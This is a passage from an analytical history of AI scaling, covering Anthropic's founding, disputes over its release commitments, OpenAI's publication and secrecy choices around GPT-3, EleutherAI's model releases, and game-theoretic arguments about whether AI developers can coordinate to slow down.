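Another commenter pointed out that a significant share of progress in deep learning was happening inside OpenAI. This made the staff's view harder to hold after GPT-3 than in 2018, because a company leading its field can't treat the field's pace as something outsiders decide.

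### From the scaling laws to Anthropic

Several of the people who did the most to show that AI systems improve with scale were worried about AI risk. Dario Amodei joined the Chinese company Baidu in 2014 and saw speech recognition improve smoothly as models grew. He went to OpenAI in 2016 to work on safety. Big Technology (2025), in a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, reported that OpenAI later put him in charge of GPT-3 and gave the project 50–60% of the company's computing power.

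Amodei also co-wrote the January 2020 scaling laws paper, as did his close friend Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Benjamin Mann was the second. All five later co-founded Anthropic.

The journalist Karen Hao describes Amodei's reasons in *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about OpenAI. At first he wanted a better language model for safety research. His teams had used human feedback to train an AI agent to do backflips in a simple virtual world, and he wanted a model that could discuss human values with the people giving the feedback. After GPT-2, he began to see scaling language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI. He accepted that a larger model could worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned about. He concluded that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, and use the time its lead gave it to make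 the model safe.

Hao writes that Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a training run on a few dozen chips large. Many of his colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some wanted to scale more gradually. OpenAI's leaders supported him for their own reasons. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. If Hao is right, someone who was worried about safety insisted on the larger increase in scale.

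But the plan depended on keeping the lead and controlling how OpenAI used it. The lead was short. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in June 2020, and by the end of the year DeepMind had trained a larger model. Amodei, who had planned to use the lead for safety, told Big Technology that training the models had not given him control over decisions such as when to release them.

By late 2020, Amodei's group and OpenAI's leadership disliked each other intensely. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Big Technology that the group spent half its time trying to convince other people of its views. In December, Amodei left with Clark, his sister Daniela, the researcher Chris Olah and a few others, and in 2021 they started Anthropic. According to Hao, the two sides were fighting over power as well as safety. Several of the group had complained to board members that Altman let people think they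 had a say in decisions he had already made.

Hao also reports that the scaling laws, which some of the founders had discovered, made the group hurry. One of those who left told her that the cost of training frontier models would keep "going up and up and up", so anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock". This is an unusually direct link between the scaling laws and a new entrant to the race.

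An Anthropic employee has called Hao an unreliable source on the company, but gave no examples. Some of her dates are imprecise. She writes that GPT-3's release to users roughly coincided with Geoffrey Irving's arrival at DeepMind, though he had arrived eight months earlier. But Big Technology, which interviewed Amodei and Clark, gives a similar account of Amodei's role and of the struggle before he left. The story that colleagues urged a more gradual approach, however, depends more on Hao's own reporting.

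### Why Anthropic works at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the belief that AI could change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps within ten years. The founders weren't confident that this would go well.

They argued that safety researchers need the most advanced models because some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and because some safety methods, such as debate and Constitutional AI, don't work on small models. In Constitutional AI, a model learns to revise its answers according to written principles. They admitted that such work might speed up dangerous technology, but thought that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

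The founders also hoped to influence other companies. Their early plan, according to Big Technology, was to build leading models, adopt safe practices that would pressure competitors to do the same, and publish what they learned, except for the core technical details. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". It requires Anthropic to stay close enough to the front that competitors pay attention, though not to reach AGI first. But staying that close also reduces the leader's lead.

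Anthropic has some evidence for both halves of the plan. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. If it had released Claude that summer, the rush that followed ChatGPT might have started several months earlier. In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which promised stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published policies of their own. Critics reply that these policies were weak and distracted governments from binding rules. Anthropic loosened its own policy in 2026.

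In a public note titled *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak found the company's case unpersuasive because it hardly discussed incentives. He argued that its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that the claim that they could resist it needed much more justification. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

Some of that pressure is now visible at Anthropic, which by July 2025 had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, according to Big Technology. In a leaked memo about taking money from Gulf states, Amodei wrote that the promise of future investment could give the investors "soft power" over the company. He thought Anthropic should take what money it could get without making concessions, and refuse if the investors asked for any.

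Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. In 2024 it opposed the first version of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a disaster rather than enforce safety standards beforehand. After the bill's sponsors changed it, Amodei wrote in cautious support to the governor, who vetoed it. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Most of his competitors did less, but he wanted the laws to require little beyond transparency.

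### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, came away from conversations with Amodei believing that the company had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier when it launched a model. Gwern Branwen had the same impression after talking to Amodei at length in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first, so that it could keep up without driving the race.

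Anthropic's first releases were consistent with this. Claude 2 could read longer texts than its competitors, but Branwen considered it substantially weaker than GPT-4. Then in March 2024, Anthropic launched Claude 3 and announced that the family set "new industry benchmarks". A LessWrong post, *Anthropic AI made the right call*, defended the launch. One commenter on the post quoted the announcement alongside the alleged promise to Moskovitz and accused Anthropic's staff of lying about the company's plans.

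Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, remembered things differently. He had tried to understand the company's strategy before joining, and had never thought it ruled out advancing the state of the art. He understood the strategy to be to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety. Other employees told a forum member that holding back might once have been a priority in practice, but had never been an explicit commitment.

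Part of the dispute is over the word "meaningfully". One defender pointed out that, except on a test of very hard science questions, Claude 3 did little better than GPT-4 on benchmarks and worse than one of GPT-4's later versions. Another forum member decided over the following weeks that the largest Claude 3 model had advanced the frontier after all. He thought the marketing contradicted the promise whether or not it had.

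Nobody has produced a written promise. Still, two people as different as Moskovitz and Branwen are unlikely to have invented the same policy independently, and the founders wrote in 2023 that they aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". Most likely, Amodei described a real intention, his listeners took it as a commitment, and the company later dropped it without saying so clearly. One forum member argued that even an honest misunderstanding would be serious, because Amodei was raising large sums for a technology he considered dangerous.

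The timing suggests that ChatGPT's success may have changed Anthropic's intention. Branwen heard about the intention in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, journalists obtained a presentation in which Anthropic told investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. It expected to need about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, four times what Google had used for PaLM. If ChatGPT's success did change the policy, a competitor's launch had made a safety-minded company give up some of its restraint, as people who feared a race had predicted. But the documents don't show what the founders were thinking, and the founders may have intended all along to build such a model without being the first to release one.

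### The charge of moderate accelerationism

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who had supported research teams at a training programme called AI Safety Camp, published an essay about Anthropic's founders. He argued that they had acted "in effect as moderate accelerationists", first by scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then by starting a company that competed on capabilities. Some readers disliked the label because it usually refers to people who want to speed up AI or social collapse for its own sake. Ellen was using it to describe the effects of the founders' choices rather than their aims. He admitted that the essay was one-sided and said he had written it because Anthropic's staff already made the opposite case well.

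Ellen mainly disputed the claim that others would soon have done the same. He guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he drew much of his evidence from Hao. She reports that a small group of OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019, which won him over just enough for Microsoft to invest $1 billion. That investment paid for the computers that trained GPT-3. She also quotes a Chinese researcher who said that no team in China could have raised $1 billion without explaining exactly what it would build and what it was for.

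Ellen's guess of a few years is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's Gopher and Google's unreleased chatbot, LaMDA. Other companies could probably have made something like ChatGPT fairly soon. It is less clear that they would have released it to the public, so the guess is more plausible for the product than for the technology behind it.

Ellen also doubted that OpenAI's lead had achieved much. OpenAI used human feedback mostly to stop its models from giving offensive or harmful answers, and he argued that customers and regulators would have forced any company to do that. He compared Amodei's group with Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher who lost her job in a dispute over a paper about how much language models should be allowed to grow. In his view, people who really put safety first would have resisted scaling as she did, even if they lost their jobs for it.

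Perhaps his best point is that concern about who leads has helped create two more competitors. The founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind once Google owned it, and the founders of Anthropic distrusted OpenAI. Each time, people in the safety community helped fund or staff the new company because they expected it to be more careful than the last. Ellen acknowledged that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI about releasing models, but replied that it was still reckless.

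The Anthropic employee who criticised Hao, and who had joined in 2021, also replied to the essay. The reply disputed many of the essay's factual claims and defended the value of the company's published safety research. The employee had written down conditions for resigning, none of which had been met. They included a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy and the abolition of the trust that appoints part of Anthropic's board, unless something good replaced it. The reply is evidence that at least one informed insider remained convinced, but readers could not check much of the employee's case because it rested on confidential information.

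### The investor who refused

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, answered Ellen's criticism of its funders. He said critics wrongly implied that AI would advance much more slowly without his money. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and he thought Anthropic could have raised the same amount from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. As he understood it, the founders had preferred sympathetic investors so that profit would matter less in their early strategy.

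Tallinn's general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that this gives him more money to donate if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work will need it most. But he accepted the criticism that his decision was correlated with those of other wealthy people worried about AI, including Moskovitz. Each could truthfully say that his own investment changed little, even if the investments together changed a lot.

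Wei Dai, a long-time LessWrong writer, declined to invest in the same round, which valued Anthropic at $1 billion. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that he trusted its leaders to be careful enough. He had read a private document by Amodei called *The Big Blob of Compute* and formed a poor impression of Amodei's views on safety. He also wanted to avoid a financial interest that might bias his judgement. Anthropic had invited several people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities to invest, and it seemed to him that the company wanted their implicit endorsement. Those investors got no voting rights, so he could not have used his shares to make the company more careful.

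By 2025 Anthropic was planning to raise money at a $170 billion valuation, so an investor in its first round would have multiplied his money many times over. When someone asked Dai whether he regretted missing the chance to give those gains away, he said he didn't, because he found it hard to identify people or projects he was confident would do more good than harm.

One commenter thought Dai could have invested in Anthropic and still criticised it publicly. Another replied that a critical investor would not be invited back, and that owning shares would make it costly to support regulation. The second commenter also argued that the safety community's endorsement had drawn in much of Anthropic's early talent. This is a stronger reason to think the first investors mattered than the money they put in, and Tallinn conceded that their names might have helped with recruitment.

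### Who does the work if careful people abstain?

Another of Ellen's readers argued that when people worried about AI risk refuse to work on capabilities, the main effect is to leave the work to researchers who care less about the risk, and any slowdown is a smaller effect. Suppose 1,000 people do frontier research and 100 of them fear a catastrophe. If all 100 leave and companies replace 80, the field loses 2% of its researchers. If its pace drops in proportion, ten years of work takes about 11 weeks longer. But the companies have hardly anyone left who would object to a dangerous decision.

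This is a good argument for an ordinary employee in 2025, when companies could easily hire someone else, but it is much weaker for the group that built GPT-3, because few other people then had both its skills and its belief in scaling. The reader accepted this distinction, saying it was fair to blame Anthropic's leaders for a significant acceleration but that one more worker would have very little effect.

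He and Ellen then found that they really disagreed about whether researchers could make AI safe by working on current models as they developed. The reader thought they could, which requires careful people at the leading companies. Ellen thought such work could not succeed, so careful staff only made the companies look safer and harder to oppose. He added that somebody hired for safety could later end up improving products. The results of the work will decide this question, and knowing how many months GPT-3 saved doesn't help much.

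By September 2026, some Anthropic staff had lost faith in the bargain. Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Cal Newport reported in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Hubinger, by then head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Although they agreed about the danger, Coxon left because of it, while Hubinger was leading research meant to reduce it.

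## Would withholding the results have helped?

OpenAI did keep GPT-3 secret for a while. *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2022), Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, including OpenAI staff whose names he changed. One of them, "Cameron", told him that the model had existed for a long time before the paper came out, and that OpenAI had delayed the paper partly because of concerns about AGI. Cameron played down the delay, saying "it's months, it doesn't really count." The wait was also tense, because OpenAI would have been hurt badly if somebody else had published first.

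Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before the GPT-3 paper appeared. He allows three months for testing and writing up, so OpenAI could have published about four months sooner. Shevlane also heard that OpenAI had delayed the scaling laws paper. If Cottier's date is right, OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 when that paper came out in January 2020, and knew how the trend continued beyond 1.5 billion parameters, where the paper's results stopped.

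The team also tried to make the GPT-3 paper boring. Cameron described it as "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. It discusses the model's weaknesses at length and gives little prominence to samples of the model's writing, which would have been the quickest way to show a casual reader what GPT-3 could do.

But another part of OpenAI was preparing to sell the model. Around January 2020, researchers had set up an internal service that let colleagues try GPT-3, because they learned more about a model when more people used it. Staff soon realised that the service might be good enough to sell, and they wanted to show Microsoft that OpenAI could make money. A product needs publicity, so the company's commercial plans worked against its researchers' efforts to avoid attention.

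Public interest in GPT-3 rose after the product's release. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July 2020. There were almost none at the start, but by about 20 July people were posting some 900 every three hours, not counting retweets. He warns that Twitter may not have given him every tweet, but the surge matches the one in Google searches. GPT-3 made up the largest share of Google searches in China, followed by South Korea. Companies in those two countries announced the first rival models of GPT-3's size the following spring. This hints at a link between public interest and the rival models, but relatively few people in China use Google, so the Chinese figure may not represent the country.

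### Guarding the model and publishing the insight

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights, the parameter values learned in training, private. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's reply, so they never had a copy of the model. This let OpenAI see how people used GPT-3, refuse applications it considered harmful and cut off anyone who broke its rules. A developer loses these powers when it lets people download a model.

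The arrangement worked only as long as nobody offered an unrestricted copy. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version and watching for misuse before releasing a larger one. Other groups undermined the plan by publishing their own copies within four to seven months. GPT-3 took so much computing power to train that nobody had published a copy by February 2022, when Shevlane was finishing his thesis. Cameron had expected this protection to last "a year, at best".

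Cohere, in Canada, and AI21 Labs, in Israel, followed OpenAI's example and sold access to their models in the same way, under very similar rules. AI21's lawyers seem to have worked from OpenAI's documents, because many mentions of AI21's name in its terms of use linked to OpenAI's charter.

These measures protected people from misuse of GPT-3, but they did nothing to stop a rival from reading the paper and building a similar model, which was the main fear of people worried about a race. Shevlane records the criticism that OpenAI had behaved like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. OpenAI concentrated on who used its model because it could control that, although the insight about scale may have been riskier.

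Connor Leahy, a leading member of EleutherAI, made this criticism most strongly. He told Shevlane that before GPT-3, most researchers had thought scaling was silly, and that this had usefully slowed progress. He thought publication was potentially "one of the most dangerous things anyone has done", and that 99.9% of the damage was done as soon as the paper came out.

OpenAI considered the effect that its critics feared before it published, according to "Robin", another member of its staff. Robin said the company saw that scaling laws would make deep learning more scientific, which might help safety, but also that they might encourage companies and governments to buy more computing power, speed up racing and change people's timelines. Robin said that such abstract arguments are hard to settle, even by looking at how people received similar papers. Robin also mentioned that researchers have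 a career interest in publishing their work.

Later models support Leahy's view that the insight mattered more than the weights. Nine of the ten GPT-3-like models on Cottier's list came out before anyone had published the weights of such a model, and their developers trained them from scratch. But his figure of 99.9% is too high, because the paper alone attracted little public attention, and some managers who approved large budgets were probably responding to the demonstrations in July.

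### What each kind of secrecy would have delayed

A developer can withhold a model's weights, the code and data used to train it, the details of the method, the result, or the fact that the model exists. Cottier estimated the effect of most of these for GPT-3 and the models that followed it. His ranges are 90% intervals, and he based many of the figures on his own judgement and conversations with a few researchers.

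| What a developer can withhold | What OpenAI did | Estimated effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld them | Publishing the weights of similar models in 2022 sped up progress on practical tasks by about two weeks (0 to 2 months) |
| Training code | Withheld it | Publication would have saved EleutherAI two months (1 to 6 months) and Meta two weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| Training data and the code to prepare it | Withheld them | The lack of them cost EleutherAI four weeks (1 to 10 weeks) |
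| Training settings | Published them | Publication saved about 8% of the computing cost of a copy (1 to 20%) |
| The result | Published it after a delay | Somebody else would have found it in six months (1 to 18 months) |
| The model's existence | Hid it for about seven months | No estimate |

The training settings include how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters. Developers normally find good settings by trying several on smaller models or shorter runs. EleutherAI couldn't afford to do this for its 20-billion-parameter model, so it based its settings on GPT-3's. Cottier guessed that this saved two weeks. For a full copy of GPT-3, he estimated the saving at about $440,000, a lot for a volunteer group but trivial for Google.

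OpenAI's secrecy about its code also delayed EleutherAI by an estimated four times as long as Meta, which had more engineers and more experienced ones. Cottier was 90% confident that code published a year or more after a model would speed up the leading developers by no more than a month, because they would already have their own. So secrecy about code mainly holds back academics, volunteers and small companies, who were unlikely to win a race to AGI.

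OpenAI never published the software it had used to spread GPT-3's training across many chips, but Nvidia and Microsoft released free tools for the same purpose. EleutherAI, AI21 Labs and Meta all used Nvidia's. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more people train large models, and no agreement among AI laboratories would have changed that. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which each published tool, dataset and smaller model makes the next copy easier to build, even if the original developer reveals nothing more.

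DeepMind and Google mainly lacked confidence that scaling would work, so for a race between the largest laboratories, the result was the important thing to withhold. But laboratories find it hard to keep results secret, because researchers want credit for their work and publishing credible results makes it easier to hire good people.

### How long could OpenAI have kept quiet?

Cameron worried that someone else would publish first. In hindsight, OpenAI had more time than its staff thought. Huawei's model, the first rival of GPT-3's size, came out 11 months after the GPT-3 paper, and Naver's came out a month after that. Both companies could learn from the paper, so they would probably have taken longer without it.

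A rival may have had a similar model almost ready in May 2020 and dropped its own paper when GPT-3 appeared. Cottier thought this was less likely than not. The rival would have wanted some return on such an expensive model and would probably have published something more original within six months, but nobody did. He concluded that OpenAI may have published unnecessarily early, though he wasn't confident. He also thought developers should check more carefully whether anybody is about to overtake them.

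DeepMind waited much longer with Gopher, publishing a year after training the model, which Cottier thinks was about nine months later than necessary. Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, told Cottier that DeepMind kept the weights, code and data private to limit the spread of things that could do harm without further alignment work. Cottier suspects that the paper was late for the same reason. While DeepMind waited, only Nvidia and Microsoft published a larger dense model, Megatron-Turing NLG, which came out two months before DeepMind's announcement. DeepMind lost some of the credit for being first, but there is little sign that the delay seriously harmed it.

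Cottier thinks GPT-3 finished training in October 2019. If OpenAI had then waited a year to publish, as long as DeepMind did, GPT-3 would have come out only about five months later than it did, and still before any rival. Waiting longer would have had diminishing returns, because DeepMind was already working on larger language models and would have learned for itself how well they performed. If Cottier's six-month estimate is right, even keeping the result secret for two years would have delayed DeepMind and Google by only about half a year.

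Secrecy by one company works better if its rivals are secretive too, because a rival that reproduces a hidden result and publishes it ends the secret for everybody. If OpenAI had published nothing and DeepMind had still held Gopher back for a year, companies such as Naver and Baidu might not have learned how well GPT-3-sized models worked until the end of 2021 or later.

A company also can't keep such a secret perfectly. People at two leading laboratories told Cottier that news of unpublished work sometimes reaches their competitors. In early 2020, a magazine article seems to have described an early version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, 11 months before OpenAI announced it. Researchers who change jobs also take their beliefs about scaling with them, even if they reveal nothing confidential. Irving left OpenAI in the month when Cottier guesses GPT-3 finished training.

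The largest obstacle to withholding the results was commercial, because OpenAI couldn't have sold access to GPT-3 while hiding what it could do. Users' demonstrations attracted far more attention than the paper. To keep the results secret, OpenAI would have had to give up its first product as well as a publication. Secrecy wouldn't have slowed OpenAI itself, except by making it harder to raise money. It would have lengthened OpenAI's lead over DeepMind and Google, which would have helped only if OpenAI used the extra time for safety.

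### Why EleutherAI released models

Leahy thought that GPT-3's developers had done great harm by revealing that it worked, yet his own group, EleutherAI, was trying to copy GPT-3 and give the copy away. In 2019 he had built a copy of GPT-2 and decided not to release it. He told Shevlane that GPT-3 was different because later models could be very risky, so researchers without much money needed to examine GPT-3 closely while they could.

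His two positions are compatible. If most of the harm comes from the insight, which nobody can take back once it is public, then releasing a model weaker than the best ones adds little. But researchers who want to look inside a model need its weights. The early paper *GPT NeoX 20B* describes the release of the group's largest model, along with copies saved every 1,000 training steps. Its developers hoped the copies would help people study how a model changes as it learns, and be useful for AI safety and for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. EleutherAI later explained that it had started training large models because researchers like its own members needed hands-on access to technology like GPT-3, and at the time could get it only by training such models themselves.

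The group stopped at 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. A participant has said that reluctance to race was one reason, but it can't have been the main one early on. By December 2020 the team was ready to give up on a full-sized model because Google couldn't lend it enough chips. CoreWeave then offered its own, but in April 2021 Leahy said the project was waiting for hundreds of processors that CoreWeave had ordered but not received because of the global shortage. Sid Black, one of the model's main developers, told Cottier that with more chips the group could probably have matched GPT-3, though he later put the chance at 40 to 50%. The group's restraint is hard to judge because, without enough chips, it didn't have to decide whether to hold back.

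EleutherAI's releases probably did little to speed up the leading companies, which were already well ahead. The group helped Meta a little, since Meta trained its copy of GPT-3 partly on text EleutherAI had collected. Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director, criticised Google for lending chips to the project. He argued that Google was helping others release models with serious ethical problems without having to say whether it approved of the releases.

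### What secrecy would have cost

If OpenAI had withheld both papers, people outside the company would have missed a warning. Jones went to work on AI safety because of GPT-3. Cotra used the 2020 scaling laws in her forecast, and others changed their minds about whether AGI needed another breakthrough. Without the papers, many of these people would have kept preparing for slower, different progress. The public and governments would have known even less, and almost no one beyond a few hundred people at OpenAI could have judged whether the company was being careful.

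A simple comparison shows when the extra time is worth this loss. Suppose OpenAI keeps its results secret for *s* months, which delays AGI by *m* months. While the secret lasts, outside safety researchers lose a share *f* of the value of their work, because they are studying the wrong kind of system or don't see why they should hurry. Secrecy gives them more useful time in total if

$$m > s \times f$$

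With 12 months of secrecy and a six-month delay, secrecy is better unless the researchers lose more than half the value of their work. But six months is Cottier's estimate of the delay to language model work at DeepMind and Google, and AGI itself might be delayed by only one month. In that case, secrecy is worse if the researchers lose more than a twelfth of the value. Few outside researchers worked on large language models in 2020, so the share lost, *f*, may have been small at first. It would have grown the longer the secret lasted, because more of the important research would have depended on knowing about the new models.

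The comparison leaves out how rivals would react to withheld results, which could make them either more or less careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know one another's capabilities sometimes take fewer precautions than teams that know only their own, and sometimes more. A company that reveals nothing could also frighten its competitors, who may think it is further ahead than it is.

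OpenAI's compromise, selling access to a model but keeping the weights, avoided some of these problems. Few academics had the hardware to run GPT-3 anyway. When EleutherAI released a model with 2.7 billion parameters, people complained that they couldn't use even that, and Leahy estimated that the equipment to run a model the size of GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. For most researchers, paid access to GPT-3 was more useful than a free download. But it was much less useful to those who wanted to study the network's internal workings. OpenAI also decided who could use the model and on what terms.

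Critics said that this concentrated power in OpenAI. Shevlane agreed that it gave the company power, but argued that it also made AI easier for governments to regulate, because a company that controls access can enforce rules about how people use a model. The European Union's draft AI law, for example, placed duties on the "provider" that puts a system into service. If a research group publishes a model and somebody else builds a product from it, the group may escape those duties, although it made most of the important choices. This is a good argument for keeping weights private but not for hiding results, because governments need to know about a model to write rules for it.

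### From GPT-3 to 2026

In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers would become more secretive every year. He expected them to do so to protect their lead and their commercial secrets, prevent misuse and avoid attracting regulation. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, omitted the model's size and the computing power, data and methods used to train it, citing both competition and safety. By 2026 the secrecy extended to evidence about AI's effect on research. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from METR's visit.

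Cottier also expected other developers to react by releasing their models, as Meta did when it published its copy of GPT-3 for researchers. He thought this would continue for at least five years. So far it has, and these releases have limited what secrecy can achieve. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not reveal how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a description of its training method. R1 did about as well as o1 on many tests. OpenAI had kept its method secret but announced that it worked, so competitors knew what to look for.

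Models that anyone can download have also come closer to the best closed ones. Meta's copy of GPT-3 came out 23 months after the original. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best available ones by an average of about three months since 2023. The lag changes with each release, and the estimate excludes unreleased models that companies use internally, so the leaders' real advantage is larger.

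Leading companies now publish much less about their methods than OpenAI did in 2020, but they publicize their models' abilities far more because they need to attract customers and investors. Withholding methods makes a model harder to copy, but it doesn't hide the fact that the model works. That fact was the part of the GPT-3 paper that Leahy and other critics most wanted OpenAI to keep secret.

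## Can developers slow down once they believe in scaling?

Once everybody knew that scaling worked, secrecy could no longer slow it, but developers could still agree to scale more slowly. For years most of the safety community thought this was hopeless, because a developer that slows down alone may only lose its lead to one that doesn't. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed training for safety reasons, and leading figures at both companies wanted rules that would also bind their competitors.

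### When does a developer gain by slowing down?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts compared several simple games in her essay *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two developers each decide whether to build a powerful AI or hold back. Building costs 1 point. If only one of them builds and the AI is safe, the builder takes everything the other has, which is worth 10 points. But if anybody builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each of them 10 points. A developer that builds alone can therefore expect

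$$10(1-p) - 10p - 1 = 9 - 20p$$

If both build, neither gets ahead, and each can expect −1 − 10*p*. A developer that holds back while its rival builds loses 10 points either way, to the rival or to the disaster. Grace made up the numbers and used a 50% risk for her mixed case. The same rules give one developer's expected payoff at other levels of risk:

| | 10% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
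| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival holds back | 7 | −1 | −10 |
| It holds back, the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −2 | −6 | −10.5 |

At a 10% risk, a developer does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and get −2, although both would get 0 if they held back. At 50%, each developer does better by matching its rival, so it would hold back if it were sure its rival would too. At 95%, it should hold back even if its rival builds.

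With these payoffs, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster reaches 45%, which is far higher than most researchers' estimates. But Grace treats a disaster as no worse than losing to a rival. If each developer loses 100 points in a disaster instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 8%. Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk of human extinction at 5–10%, so a developer who shared that view might or might not face a prisoner's dilemma.

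Above the boundary, the difficulty is trust. Suppose the risk is 50%, a disaster costs 10 points, and a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*. Holding back is better when

$$-10(1-t) > -t - 6(1-t), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad t > 0.8$$

At a 60% risk, the confidence it needs falls to 50%. Developers who fear the technology more need less trust in one another.

Inspectors can give a developer the missing confidence that its rival has stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, that isn't enough, because a developer that knew its rival was holding back would gain 7 points by building. Inspection helps there only if it reveals a project early enough for the rival to start its own and catch up. Neither developer can then build alone, so the choice is between both holding back, for 0 points each, and both building, for −2 each. A fine of more than 7 points for building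 would also remove the temptation.

Grace's game leaves out the good that AI might do. At a 10% risk, if safe AI brought each developer a further 3 points no matter who built it, both would prefer both building to neither building, so they would have no reason to agree to stop. They might still want to go slower if the extra time lowered the risk.

Evidence that scaling works can therefore give developers who expect the next model to be valuable and safe more reason to race, and those who expect it to be dangerous more reason to look for a deal. The 2020 papers gave developers a way to forecast a model's loss but no way to estimate *p*.

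Grace also built a spreadsheet in which developers divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and a developer that puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race. The developer should still choose safety, because half the value of its safety work passes to the rival, and losing to a fairly safe rival is better than winning with unsafe AI. This result depends on the rival using the research. Grace thought her models probably weren't very good but were enough to show that racing isn't the obvious choice.

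### From hopeless to worth trying

Grace published her essay three weeks after ChatGPT's release. She thought the safety community had applied a double standard. It had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, then dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious because it would mean persuading a lot of people.

She answered the claim that nobody can stop a valuable technology with examples from history. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement. Neglect also delays inventions. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody tried seriously to make a drug from it until 1939. Gwern Branwen had similarly said in 2020 that companies often fail to make obvious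 improvements.

These cases show that restraint is common. They are less helpful for judging whether AI companies could slow down after ChatGPT. A ban on cloning threatened few existing businesses, while AI companies soon had millions of customers and enormous investments to recover.

Grace also thought that people pictured coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Her counterexample was that the whole world avoids eating sand because hardly anyone wants to. If building advanced AI would probably kill the people who build it, accurate information might persuade many of them not to. She also suggested shared rules for when laboratories should pause, limits on chip supply, and less publication. She cited the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues, who tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. Some scientists sent papers to journals to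 establish who had made a discovery first, then asked the editors not to print them. A similar arrangement might have eased OpenAI's fear that somebody would publish before it did, though it would not have helped the company attract customers.

Grace thought even a year or two of delay would be worthwhile, because safety research would continue, relations between countries might improve and the public might change its mind. She guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown. She didn't commit to any particular measure, and mainly asked people to think about the idea before rejecting it.

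Slowing AI down became a much more common goal in the community around that time. Some readers still objected that delay would build an overhang and make later progress more abrupt. Another reader thought that labs had too few good safety ideas and too few people to carry them out, and that they could be more careful in many ways without stopping anything.

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to cover every important developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and they asked governments to impose it if the companies didn't agree quickly.

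None of the leading laboratories agreed. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In December Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than twice as much compute as GPT-4.

Critics on LessWrong expected the signatories to keep asking for six-month extensions until a less scrupulous country got ahead. One also feared that companies would hurry if they thought a law was coming. But another participant thought a pause might work for the next generation of models, even if it was too late for GPT-4's, as long as the large companies agreed. That is plausible, because few others could afford such a model at the time.

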